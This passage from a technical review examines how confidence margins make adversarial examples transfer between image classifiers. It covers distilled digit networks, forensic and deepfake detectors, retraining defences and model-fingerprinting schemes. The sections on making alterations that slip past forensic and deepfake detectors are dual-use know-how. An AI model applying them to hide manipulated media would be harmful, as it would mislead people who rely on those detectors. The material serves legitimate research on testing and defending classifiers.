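In Carlini and Wagner's networks, a temperature of 100 raised the average L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) from 5.8 to 482. The gradients of the probabilities became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so several earlier attacks had no gradient to follow. The decision boundary was only somewhat further away. A direct attack with a random target class needed an average L2 change of 2.2, compared with 1.76 on an ordinary network.

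Carlini and Wagner then repeated the half-data test with a distilled victim and an ordinary source. Transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. They do not explain why a larger κ was needed. The greater distance to the distilled network's boundary may explain part of the increase. The victim's inflated logits cannot be the cause, because κ applies to the source's logits, and multiplying all of the victim's logits by 100 does not change its predictions.

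In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the Carlini–Wagner attack against a distilled MNIST network and published the whole curve. The percentages are the shares of attacks that made the victim choose the target class.

| κ | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Average L2 change, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 42.2% | 6.5% | 0% | 2.00 |
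| 20 | 92.9% | 44.4% | 2.4% | 3.32 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 78.1% | 23.0% | 4.15 |
| 40 | 100% | 87.4% | 21.0% | 4.98 |
| 50 | 100% | 80.6% | 0.5% | 5.64 |
| 60 | 100% | 67.9% | 0% | 6.40 |

The choice of target class matters as much as κ. At κ = 20 the attack nearly always worked for the easiest target and almost never for the hardest. The last column averages only over attacks that succeeded on the victim, so the 1.03 in the first row describes the 1.1% of attacks that transferred without any margin. Over all attacks on an undefended network at κ = 0, the average change was 1.97, so the change at κ = 40 was again about two and a half times as large.

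### When κ is too large

For random targets, transfer in Chen and colleagues' test peaked at 87.4% and then fell. They attribute the fall to the search, which may find no image that meets a very large κ. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the same explanation for an attack that uses a different solver. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, alternates between shortening the distance and raising the margin. Against a distilled network, the attack's success rate for random targets peaked at nearly 98%, at κ = 50. Above 50 the rate fell because examples with the required margin became hard to find even on the undefended source network.

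These success rates count a failed search as a failed attack, so the fall is not evidence that an image with a margin of 60 transfers less well than one with a margin of 40. The attacks were also close to the limit of how much a pixel can change. At κ = 60, the largest change to any single pixel averaged 0.98 in Chen and colleagues' successful attacks, and a change of 1 turns a black pixel white.

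Their own attack, EAD, keeps the same κ term but also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the alteration in fewer pixels. It transferred 98.6% of the time for random targets at κ = 50, and 87% for the hardest target, where the Carlini–Wagner attack never exceeded 30.5%. At κ = 40 it transferred 95.2% of the time with a slightly smaller L2 change. Some of that advantage may come from fewer failed searches, but the results suggest that two alterations with the same margin and similar size can differ in how well they transfer.

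### A new seed instead of new data

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) tested the smallest kind of retraining, in which only the random seed changes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and counted only images that both the source and victim networks classified correctly before the attack. They trained some networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Adam, two standard methods for updating a network's weights.

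| Network | Training method | Transfer, κ = 0 | Transfer, κ = 30 | L2 change, κ = 0 | L2 change, κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 3.9% | 82.9% | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 3.1% | 25.1% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| VGG11 | SGD | 6.3% | 95.1% | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| VGG11 | Adam | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0.23 | 0.37 |

At κ = 0, changing only the random seed defeated more than nine in ten attacks. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute this to alterations tailored to one particular network, which is what the nearest-crossing argument predicts. At κ = 30, most attacks survived between SGD-trained networks. For ResNet18, the change to the image grew more than fivefold but was still small for a photograph. An L2 change of 0.99, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, alters each by less than 2% of its range. For the MNIST attacks with an L2 change of 5.1, the figure is 18%.

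Another attack in the same study suggests that the margin attack did poorly on Adam-trained networks because a κ of 30 changed the image too little, not because the margin failed to help. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a maximum-confidence attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, transferred between Adam-trained ResNet18 networks 98.2% of the time, so these networks were easy to fool with transferred attacks. PGD's average L2 change was 1.43, about five times the change made with a κ of 30. The change needed to reach a given κ depends on the scale of the source network's logits.

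Swapping the training methods supports this reading. At κ = 30, attacks from SGD-trained ResNet18 networks fooled Adam-trained ones 88.3% of the time, but attacks in the opposite direction succeeded only 14.9% of the time. The low rate was due to the source networks. Adam itself may not be the cause, because the study lists weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only for the networks trained with SGD.

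### Spotting extreme logits

A very large margin can make an attack detectable. In Ozbulak and colleagues' 2018 study, the highest logit that ResNet-50 produced for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, while their most heavily optimised adversarial image reached about 4,000. This difference was not visible in the probabilities, because the network was almost fully confident in both kinds of image.

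The same three researchers then built a detector based on this difference, described in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019). For each class, they compute the first and third quartiles, Q1 and Q3, of the logits of correctly classified training images. The detector flags any image whose logit exceeds Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1). For example, if Q1 is 12, Q3 is 18 and k is 3, the threshold is 36. With k = 3, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any data set. For their main test, they chose the smallest k that flagged no genuine images.

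They report that this detector covers 26% of the adversarial space on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10, and 75% to 89% on ImageNet, depending on the network. These percentages are shares of a range of logits, and the share of attacks caught could be quite different. For example, if the threshold is 50 and the strongest attack reaches 200, the detector covers the upper 150 logits, or 75% of the range, but it never catches an attacker who stops at 49.

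Ozbulak and colleagues concede this, and say that an attacker who knows the threshold can limit the logit during the search. They propose the detector as a low-compute first check before a more complex defence. It could still hinder an attacker when the margin needed for transfer would push the logit above the threshold. Their experiments do not show how often that happens, because they measured how high the attacks could drive the logits but did not test whether attacks kept below the threshold still transfer.

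Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, paired a detector with a classifier trained to resist low-confidence transferred attacks. Their network has a second output that should name a fixed partner class for each ordinary answer, and the detector rejects an image when the two outputs do not match. The detector caught up to 98.7% of high-confidence adversarial examples. The paper mostly leaves out attackers who know everything about the defence, on the grounds that such attacks are nearly impossible to stop.

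In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each one. One defence gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of attacks computed on an undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They also computed high-confidence examples on a second copy of the defended network, trained on the other half of the data. These succeeded against the first copy 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.3.

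### High-confidence examples as a test of defences

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2016 paper by advising anyone who proposes a defence to attack the defended network directly with a strong method. They also recommended showing that high-confidence examples computed on an undefended network fail on the defended one. This transfer test works even when a defence hides the gradients that a direct attack would follow. Low-confidence examples would make the test too easy to pass. For example, only 1.1% of examples transferred to a distilled network at κ = 0.

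A single value of κ is not enough to compare defences. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) recommends running the attack at several values, grouping the results by L2 distance and comparing transfer within each group. This prevents a defence from looking strong merely because attacks on it made smaller changes at the same κ. It also partly separates the effect of the confidence margin from that of the size of the change, which the original half-data test did not do.

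Recent evaluations follow the advice only in part. Many still test transfer, but often with attacks that fix the size of the change and push the target logit as high as possible, as do several methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed in 2026. These attacks usually produce a large margin without anyone setting κ. The minimum-distance attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* cannot replace a high-confidence transfer test.

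Carlini and Wagner's 2016 test may also be too easy to pass because its attacks are computed on an undefended source network. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for using only undefended sources. When the attacker could also choose a defended source, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. A defence could therefore pass the 2016 test and still be vulnerable to attacks computed on a similarly defended network.

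Low transfer rates still appear in new work. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found some transfer between every pair of models, but the rate for one pair was only 0.6%. A rate that low is hard to interpret without knowing the margin, κ. In Chen and colleagues' test, raising κ from 0 to 40 increased transfer between one pair of networks from 1.1% to 87.4%.

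## Image forensics: the same detector trained on different photographs

The digit experiments split one uniform collection of images, so both networks learned from nearly the same kind of data. Two organisations training the same detector are more likely to use photographs from different cameras. Researchers have tested this case in image forensics, where earlier studies had found that attacks rarely transfer.

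A forensic detector tests whether someone has processed a photograph, for example by resizing it, adding noise or applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. These operations leave faint statistical patterns among neighbouring pixels. Most detectors in this section have two classes, "untouched" and "altered". The attack starts from an altered photograph and its target class is always "untouched", because a forger wants to hide the alteration.

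### Why earlier attacks rarely transferred

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) trained one copy of a small network on RAISE, a collection of uncompressed camera pictures, and another on VISION, a collection of smartphone and tablet pictures. One of the attacks tested was the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which repeatedly changes every pixel by the same small amount and stops once the network under attack is wrong. With a small step, attacks on the RAISE-trained detector of median filtering fooled the VISION-trained detector 4% of the time. A step ten times as large raised this to 84.5%, but it also raised the average pixel change from 0.26 to 2.53 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255 and left visible artefacts in smooth areas. The small-step attacks may therefore have failed largely because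 they stopped so early.

Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, suggest that gradient attacks transfer poorly because they only have to cross one detector's boundary, whereas restoring the patterns of an untouched photograph should fool any detector. But transfer wasn't always poor, even in the early studies. In one test, Gragnaniello's team changed every pixel by one grey level to fool one network, then ran the altered images through a second. The second network still caught 99.96% of the images filtered with a 7-by-7-pixel median window, but only 45% of those filtered with a 3-by-3 window and fewer than 0.1% of the heavily compressed ones.

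Even partial retraining could undo an attack. In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) kept a network's convolutional layers and retrained only the layers after them, on a subset of the original data. One retrained resizing detector caught 89.8% of the images that PGD had altered to fool the original, but another, with a different architecture, caught only 0.6% of those altered by I-FGSM. The researchers also doubted that a "safe margin" would necessarily make attacks stronger. Two of them, Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi, soon tested that idea with Wenjie Li and Rongrong Ni.

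### A stop rule based on the margin

*Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) changes when an attack stops. The attack runs until the logit for "untouched" exceeds the logit for "altered" by more than c, and it counts as a failure if it never reaches that margin. With two classes, this difference is the confidence margin, so c has the same role as κ. In preliminary experiments, the team had let attacks run until image quality fell to a set level, but larger changes did not reliably make attacks stronger.

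They applied the rule to four algorithms: I-FGSM, a version of it with momentum (which carries part of each step's direction into the next), PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adding momentum made little difference. The Carlini–Wagner loss already includes κ, but standard software sometimes returned images below the requested margin.

The three architectures were BSnet and BC+net, forensic networks with three and nine convolutional layers, and VGG-16, which has thirteen. Li and colleagues trained them on greyscale patches of 128 by 128 pixels, cut from about 2,000 photographs in each of the two collections. Before any attack, the detectors were right at least 96.6% of the time. Each test used 500 attacked patches. The attacks reached the required margin on the source in all or nearly all cases, so failed searches hardly affect these results, although they lowered transfer rates for digits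 at very high κ.

### The same network, other photographs

In the cleanest test, the source and victim models differ only in their training photographs. Both are BSnet networks that detect median filtering, with the source trained on RAISE and the victim on VISION. The attack is Carlini–Wagner, and the pixel changes are calculated from the reported image quality.

| c | Transfer rate | Image quality | Typical pixel change |
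|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 72.0 dB | 0.06 grey levels |
| 50 | 60.0% | 52.2 dB | 0.63 |
| 80 | 82.0% | 47.8 dB | 1.04 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 45.2 dB | 1.40 |

With no margin, one attack in 500 survived the change of photographs. At c = 100, 19 in 20 did.

The quality measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If MSE is the average squared change per pixel, then

PSNR = 10 × log10(255² / MSE).

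A higher PSNR means a smaller change to the image. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of 48.13 dB. Each 20 dB drop means the typical change (the square root of the MSE) is ten times larger, so the drop from 72.0 to 45.2 dB means the change grew by a factor of 10^(26.8/20), or about 22.

The increase is far steeper than for digits, but it starts from a tiny minimum, and 1.4 grey levels is only about 0.5% of the range. Li and colleagues consider quality good above 30 dB. That threshold may be too low, since Barni and colleagues saw artefacts from I-FGSM at 40 dB in their 2018 study.

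Saving the image might undo the smallest attacks, because an ordinary image file stores whole grey levels and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. At a PSNR of 72.0 dB, at most 1.6% of pixels can have changed by half a level or more, since a larger share would make the MSE too high for that PSNR. A margin can therefore help an attack survive saving, before the image reaches a second detector.

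Treating both detectors' boundaries as straight gives a rough estimate of how differently the detectors respond. At c = 50, the change was about ten times the minimum, and 60% of attacks transferred. If both boundaries are equally far from the image, a tenfold change just reaches the second detector's boundary when the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The true angle may be smaller, because the search picks places where the source detector's boundary is unusually close.

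### Changing the architecture as well

The next table shows Carlini–Wagner transfer at c = 0 and at the largest c in each test. R and V stand for RAISE and VISION, and the last column gives image quality at the largest c.

| What differs | Task | Source → victim | c = 0 | Largest c | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Median filter | BSnet R → BSnet V | 0.2% | 95.0% | 45.2 dB |
| Photographs | Median filter | VGG-16 R → VGG-16 V | 0.4% | 91.6% | 54.9 dB |
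| Photographs | Resizing | BSnet R → BSnet V | 9.8% | 39.2% | 45.9 dB |
| Photographs | Resizing | VGG-16 R → VGG-16 V | 5.6% | 65.2% | 45.7 dB |
| Photographs | Noise | BSnet R → BSnet V | 0.2% | 95.4% | 45.5 dB |
| Architecture | Median filter | VGG-16 R → BSnet R | 8.4% | 91.2% | 48.1 dB |
| Architecture | Median filter | BSnet R → BC+net R | 0.2% | 83.6% | 45.2 dB |
| Architecture | Resizing | VGG-16 R → BSnet R | 1.2% | 64.4% | 32.2 dB |
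| Architecture | Resizing | BSnet R → BC+net R | 0.4% | 80.4% | 34.0 dB |
| Architecture | Noise | VGG-16 R → BSnet R | 1.2% | 79.9% | 49.5 dB |
| Both | Median filter | BSnet V → BC+net R | 0.0% | 78.0% | 45.1 dB |
| Both | Resizing | BSnet V → BC+net R | 0.8% | 17.0% | 33.6 dB |

For median filtering and noise, adding a margin raised transfer from under 10% to at least 78%, whether the architecture or the training photographs changed. Attacks transferred less well for resizing, where changing the photographs sometimes reduced transfer more than changing the architecture. At c = 50, Carlini–Wagner attacks on the RAISE-trained BSnet fooled BC+net, trained on the same photographs, 82.4% of the time, but fooled the VISION-trained BSnet only 39.2% of the time. The other three algorithms fooled the two models about equally often.

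The noise manipulation added random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level. The attack with 95.4% transfer changed pixels by about 1.35 levels, so hiding the noise from the other detector changed the photograph more than adding the noise had.

The required c depends heavily on the source network. For median filtering, attacks built on VGG-16 needed a c of 13, while those built on BSnet needed 100. VGG-16's margin also grew very unevenly with distance from the original image. Raising c from 0 to 12 increased the typical pixel change from 0.09 to 0.47 grey levels, but raising it from 12 to 13 more than doubled the change, to 1.0. That one-logit increase raised transfer to BSnet from 50.6% to 91.2%. If an attacker had chosen c = 12 because it worked on another network, almost half the attacks would have failed to transfer.

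### Resizing detectors and the limits of a margin

The weakest result in the table is for resizing when both the photographs and the architecture changed. Even at c = 400, transfer ranged from 17.0% for Carlini–Wagner to 40.0% for PGD, with image quality between 31 and 34 dB. The typical pixel change was 5 to 7 grey levels, roughly a hundred times the Carlini–Wagner minimum.

The choice of source detector may matter more here than changing the training data and architecture together. This test used a VISION-trained source, while the resizing tests with only one change used RAISE-trained sources. In the 2018 study by Barni and colleagues, even without a change of architecture, coarse-step attacks on resizing detectors transferred from RAISE to VISION 69.2% of the time but from VISION to RAISE only 0.2% of the time. For median filtering, attacks still transferred 78.0% of the time when both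 the training data and architecture changed.

Transfer between the BC+net and BSnet resizing detectors was also one-sided, even though both were trained on RAISE. For attacks made on BC+net, increasing c raised transfer to BSnet from at most 2% to only about 20% within the limit on image quality. Carlini–Wagner attacks in the opposite direction transferred 85.2% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from BC+net to a nearly vanishing gradient, which gives the search little information about which way to move. Requiring more confidence from BC+net then does not bring the image closer to the region that BSnet classifies as untouched.

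Changing a detector's classes can also block transfer. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021) compared networks that had the same architecture and training data but different classes. Some networks only separated untouched images from altered ones, while others also classified the type of alteration or its exact settings. I-FGSM attacks on the two-class networks did not fool any of the more detailed networks in any of the six architectures tested. These attacks ran for 100 steps, so they may not have stopped near the decision boundary, but Zhao and Stamm did not measure their margins.

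### Crossing the victim's boundary twice

A larger margin can also reduce transfer. Carlini–Wagner attacks on BSnet's resizing detector transferred to BC+net 82.4% of the time at c = 50 and 85.2% at c = 80, but only 80.4% at c = 100, a net loss of 24 images out of 500 from c = 80. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger margin pushed some images across the victim's boundary twice.

The resized photograph is like a dot on a sheet of paper, and the attack moves the dot to the right. The source classifies everything more than 1 cm to the right as "untouched". The victim classifies the strip from 2 cm to 6 cm as "untouched" and everything on either side as "altered".

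With no margin, the attack stops just past 1 cm. The source is wrong, but the victim is still right because the dot hasn't reached the strip. With a moderate c, the attack continues to 4 cm, where both detectors are wrong. With a larger c, it continues to 7 cm. The source is even more confident in its error, but the dot has left the strip, so the victim again correctly labels the photograph "altered".

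The attacker cannot detect the second crossing, because the margin on the source model keeps growing. The bound for curved boundaries also guaranteed transfer only up to a maximum overshoot.

Two-class detectors may be especially prone to this effect. When an image leaves the victim's "untouched" region, the only other class is the correct one. With a thousand classes, it could land in another wrong class, which would still count as a success for an untargeted attack. A heavily distorted image also has less in common with untouched photographs, so a victim might classify it as altered. Li and colleagues illustrate the double crossing with a drawing and offer it as a possible explanation. The loss was small in their tests, and transfer at c = 100 was still far above the 0.4% at c = 0.

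### Random resizing instead of a margin

Li and colleagues compared their rule with an input-diversity attack. On some steps, this attack randomly shrinks the image, pads it back to full size, and computes the gradient on the result. The change it makes has to work on several versions of the image, which should make it less specific to one network. The table pairs results with roughly similar transfer rates.

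| Task | Source → victim | Input diversity | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | BSnet R → BSnet V | 92.4% at 40.2 dB | 95.0% at 45.2 dB (Carlini–Wagner) |
| Median filter | VGG-16 R → VGG-16 V | 97.8% at 41.4 dB | 96.6% at 47.9 dB (I-FGSM) |
| Noise | VGG-16 R → BSnet R | 48.0% at 46.8 dB | 52.0% at 53.8 dB (Carlini–Wagner) |
| Resizing | BSnet R → BC+net R | 77.0% at 35.3 dB | 82.4% at 45.9 dB (Carlini–Wagner) |
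| Resizing | VGG-16 R → VGG-16 V | 82.6% at 41.8 dB | 82.8% at 41.1 dB (I-FGSM) |
| Resizing | BSnet R → BSnet V | 72.6% at 43.8 dB | 67.2% at 41.7 dB (I-FGSM) |

In the first four rows, the margin attack achieved similar or better transfer with a much smaller change. A gap of 5 dB means the input-diversity attack changed pixels about 1.8 times as much, and a gap of 10.6 dB means about 3.4 times as much. In the last row, the input-diversity attack achieved better transfer with a smaller change. Its advantage there was clearer when its image quality was close to the margin attack's 41.7 dB, as it reached 80.0% transfer at 41.2 dB.

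The settings favoured the margin attacks at high quality. For median filtering and resizing, each input-diversity step changed pixels by one grey level, so a single step lowered quality to about 48 dB. A finer step might have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined, but they did not test this.

### Deepfake detectors

Research on forensic detectors has since turned to deepfakes and other AI-generated media. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors of synthetic speech with a mixture of high-confidence and low-confidence examples. Between 36% and 42% of the examples transferred, depending on the victim model, and most of those had high confidence. That fits the pattern for photographs, but the paper doesn't report transfer rates by confidence level. If most of the examples had high confidence to begin with, most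 of the successful ones would too, even if the margin didn't help.

Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure transfer between image detectors, but none compares different margins, so they can't confirm or refute the rise that Li and colleagues found. They do show how much the source and the training data still matter.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, found that PGD attacks fooled a second detector 89.8% of the time when its architecture differed but its training data was the same. The success rate was 65.1% when only the training data differed, and 66.7% when both did. As with the Carlini–Wagner attacks on resizing detectors, changing the training data protected the victim model more than changing the architecture did.

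*RAID* (2025) tests detectors of AI-generated images and found that attacks transferred mostly between detectors of the same architecture family. Attacks computed on two of the seven detectors transferred poorly to all the others, succeeding at most 34.5% of the time for one and 18.5% for the other. The benchmark allowed changes of up to 16 or 32 grey levels per pixel, so even a large limit did not make attacks from these two detectors transfer well.

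In the largest comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They tested attacks made on each detector against all the others. One attack, similar to the one Li and colleagues had proposed, combined a required margin of 1 logit with small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. It transferred 19.52% of the time on average, compared with 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks used to measure robustness. Both could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, and both fooled their source detectors more than 99% of the time. The comparison doesn't show how much the margin contributed, because the margin was always 1 and the random transformations were always present.

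When Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors matched on their other features, sharing training data raised the transfer rate of the margin attack by 19 percentage points, but that of AutoAttack by only 3. Sharing an architecture raised AutoAttack's rate by 22 points and the margin attack's by 13. The type of attack therefore affects which differences between detectors protect the victim. An attacker who can try many sources poses a much larger risk than the low averages suggest. When they counted an image as vulnerable if either attack from any eligible source fooled the victim, the average success rate was 64.48%. This excludes sources that shared the victim's architecture or whose training data included all of the victim's manipulated training images.

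## Networks retrained from copied weights: a defence and an ownership test

The digit and forensics experiments used victim networks trained separately from the source. A victim can also start as an exact copy of the source and then be trained further, which moves its boundary. A defender may want this because it can make attacks computed on the original fail. The owner of a stolen network instead keeps a set of inputs near the original boundary and hopes that the copy will still classify them the same way after the thief retrains it. A larger confidence margin makes both the attacks and the owner's inputs more likely to keep their classifications after retraining, so it helps the owner and hurts the defender.

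### Perturb, retrain and vote

Manufacturers often ship the same network in every product. An attacker who extracts it from one car can compute attacks on it, such as stickers for road signs, and use them against every car with that network. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes that each device make its own networks instead.

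The device copies the factory network and adds random noise to every weight. For each weight matrix, it draws the noise uniformly between w times the smallest weight and w times the largest. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.8 and w is 0.2, the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.16. The device then retrains the copy on the original data until accuracy on held-out images has not improved for five epochs (passes through the data), and keeps the best version. By default, it makes 20 copies this way. Each copy took 11 to 18 epochs to retrain, compared with 22 to 44 for a network trained from scratch. Making 20 road-sign networks took about 45 minutes on a small computing board.

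All the copies then classify each incoming image. At the strictest setting, any disagreement raises an alarm. The device uses the most common answer or, when the alarm sounds, asks a person to decide.

Disagreement is a sign of attack because an alteration fitted to the factory network usually fools only some of the other networks, and those it fools tend to give different wrong answers. Song and colleagues tested this with 20 networks trained from scratch. About 51% of attacks made the networks disagree. The other 49% raised no alarm because all 20 networks gave the same answer, but 99.5% of those attacks fooled none of them.

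### More copies and larger margins

At κ = 0, attacks on the original network fooled one separately trained network of the same design 6.72% of the time on MNIST, 7.17% on German road signs and 17.3% on CIFAR-10. These figures therefore do not measure transfer to a retrained copy. They also count any wrong answer as a success, and the CIFAR-10 network got about 20% of unaltered photographs wrong, so ordinary mistakes may account for much of the 17.3%.

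Song and colleagues then raised κ as high as 95. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose with the size of the change to the image. On MNIST, the change was almost invisible at κ = 0 and obvious at κ = 45, and at κ = 95 it sometimes erased the digit. They evaluated the defence at κ = 0 because they assumed an attacker wants to stay unnoticed, so their main results are for attacks with no margin.

Against those attacks, going from 3 copies to 20 raised the share detected from about 50% to more than 90%. With enough noise in the weights, the vote was correct for 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and on road signs. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, probably because the attacks started from only one photograph per class. On MNIST, the retrained copies did less well than networks trained from scratch, which resisted nearly every attack. Song and colleagues attribute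 the difference to attacks transferring less well to networks trained from scratch, which fits the idea that a retrained copy keeps part of the original network's boundary.

At its strictest setting, the defence also wrongly flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs as attacks. Lowering the required agreement to 60% reduced this to between 5% and 10%.

A larger κ should weaken both parts of the defence, but it should defeat the majority vote well before it defeats the alarm. In Ravikumar and colleagues' tests with new random seeds, attacks with κ = 30 transferred 82.9% of the time between ResNet18 networks trained with SGD, and 95.1% of the time between VGG11 networks. Suppose that 20 such networks vote, that each is fooled independently, and that every fooled network gives the same wrong answer. At 82.9%, the majority would almost always be wrong, but all 20 would agree on the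 wrong answer only about 2% of the time, so the alarm would usually still sound. At 95.1%, they would all agree on the wrong answer about 37% of the time. Unanimous errors would be more common with real networks, which are not independent, because an image that fools one is more likely to fool the next.

### Attacks recomputed after retraining

The defence depends on keeping the copies secret. Song and colleagues call them "quasi-secret", because an attacker can know the factory network and the retraining procedure but not the random noise. The attacker could follow the procedure to make similar copies, then search for an image that fools all of them. The evaluation covered only attacks computed on the factory network, so it did not test this one.

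In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) tested retraining against an attacker with access to the retrained network. They attacked a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with two minimum-distance methods, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. For each method, they added 50,000 attack images with correct labels to the training set and retrained the network. The retrained network correctly classified 90.13% of the DeepFool images and 90.80% of the Carlini–Wagner images in a separate test set, close to its accuracy of about 92% on ordinary photographs. But when they computed new attacks on the retrained network, each method fooled it 99% of the time. They found the same pattern on TinyImageNet, an image collection with 200 classes.

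The 99% shows that errors were still easy to find, but retraining may have had some effect. Both methods can keep enlarging the change until the network is wrong, so they succeed on almost any network. A better measure of robustness would be how much larger the new changes had to be.

Retraining worked better against a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. This attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network 82% of the time before retraining and 13% afterwards, or 26% when the training set included only 9,000 attack images. A pattern shared by every attack image is probably easier to learn than thousands of different ones.

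### IPGuard: a margin for the owner

An owner who suspects theft can often only send images to the suspect network and read its answers. In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) proposed choosing images near the decision boundary of the owner's network and recording the class that network gives each one as a fingerprint. If the suspect network gives the same class for enough of the images, it is probably a copy. The fingerprint has to survive changes that a thief makes to the network, but independently trained networks should not match it.

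To make one fingerprint image, IPGuard starts from an image of class i, picks a target class j and minimises

ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max{Z_t : t ≠ i, j} − Z_i),

where ReLU(s) is s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero once class j leads class i by at least k logits. The second is zero when no other class is above i. When both are zero, j is the answer and i is the runner-up, so the confidence margin is at least k. The parameter k therefore does the same job as κ.

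Suppose i is cat and j is dog, and the current logits are 3 for cat, 5 for dog and 2 for fox. With k = 1, both terms are zero and the search stops. With k = 5, the first term is 3, so the search continues.

Unlike the Carlini–Wagner objective, this one has no distance term. The owner doesn't need to hide the alteration, so it can be any size. Leaving out the distance term made the search much faster. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard produced 100 fingerprint images in 38 seconds, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than five and a half hours.

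### Which copies still matched

Cao and colleagues tested the fingerprints on altered copies of each network and on networks from other training runs. The table gives match rates for CIFAR-10, with each method at its best setting. "Pruning" removes weights, or whole filters, with small values and then retrains the network. FGSM is the one-step version of I-FGSM.

| Method | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 40% of weights pruned | 7/16 of filters pruned | Highest match, unrelated model |
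|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 90% | 66% | 70% | 9% | 3% |
| FGSM | 92% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 78% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 7% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 9% |

I-FGSM images stop close to the boundary. Unrelated networks rarely matched them, but heavily pruned copies also failed to match most of them. FGSM images survived pruning better, but one unrelated network matched 78% of them, more than the most heavily pruned copy did. The two methods with an adjustable margin produced images that stolen networks matched far more often than unrelated ones did. The comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect, because the methods also move images in different directions.

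Cao and colleagues measured the effect of k with a score that combines survival and uniqueness. For every match-rate threshold between 0 and 1, they took the share of stolen copies identified and the share of unrelated models cleared, kept the smaller of the two, and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), the score rose with k and then fell. On ImageNet, it had not begun to fall at k = 200. They explain that a larger k raises the match rates of both stolen copies and unrelated models. The stolen copies' rates rise faster at first, but once those copies match almost everything, raising k further mainly adds false matches.

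The best scores were 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack scored about the same. On CIFAR-100, its average L2 change was 0.64, about half of IPGuard's 1.29, so a larger change did not by itself produce a better fingerprint.

These results also show that a decision boundary moves much less when training continues from existing weights than when it starts from new random ones. On CIFAR-10, 50 networks trained from new random weights, with the same architecture and training data as the original, matched its labels on at most 9% of IPGuard's images. A copy of the original matched on all of them, even after its last layer was reset and all its layers were retrained. A margin can therefore be large enough to survive fine-tuning but far too small to transfer to a network trained from new random weights.

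### Conferrable examples

In model extraction, a thief copies a network without taking its weights, by sending it images, recording its answers and training a new network on them. Cao and colleagues did not test this, but Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) did in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, using an early version of IPGuard on CIFAR-10. Extracted copies matched 17.61% of the fingerprint images, compared with 16.29% for unrelated networks.

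Researchers usually summarise such tests with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stolen copy matches more of the fingerprint than a randomly chosen unrelated network does. IPGuard's AUC was 0.63, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Lukas and colleagues instead looked for conferrable examples, which extracted copies misclassify in the same way as the original but unrelated networks do not. They score an image as

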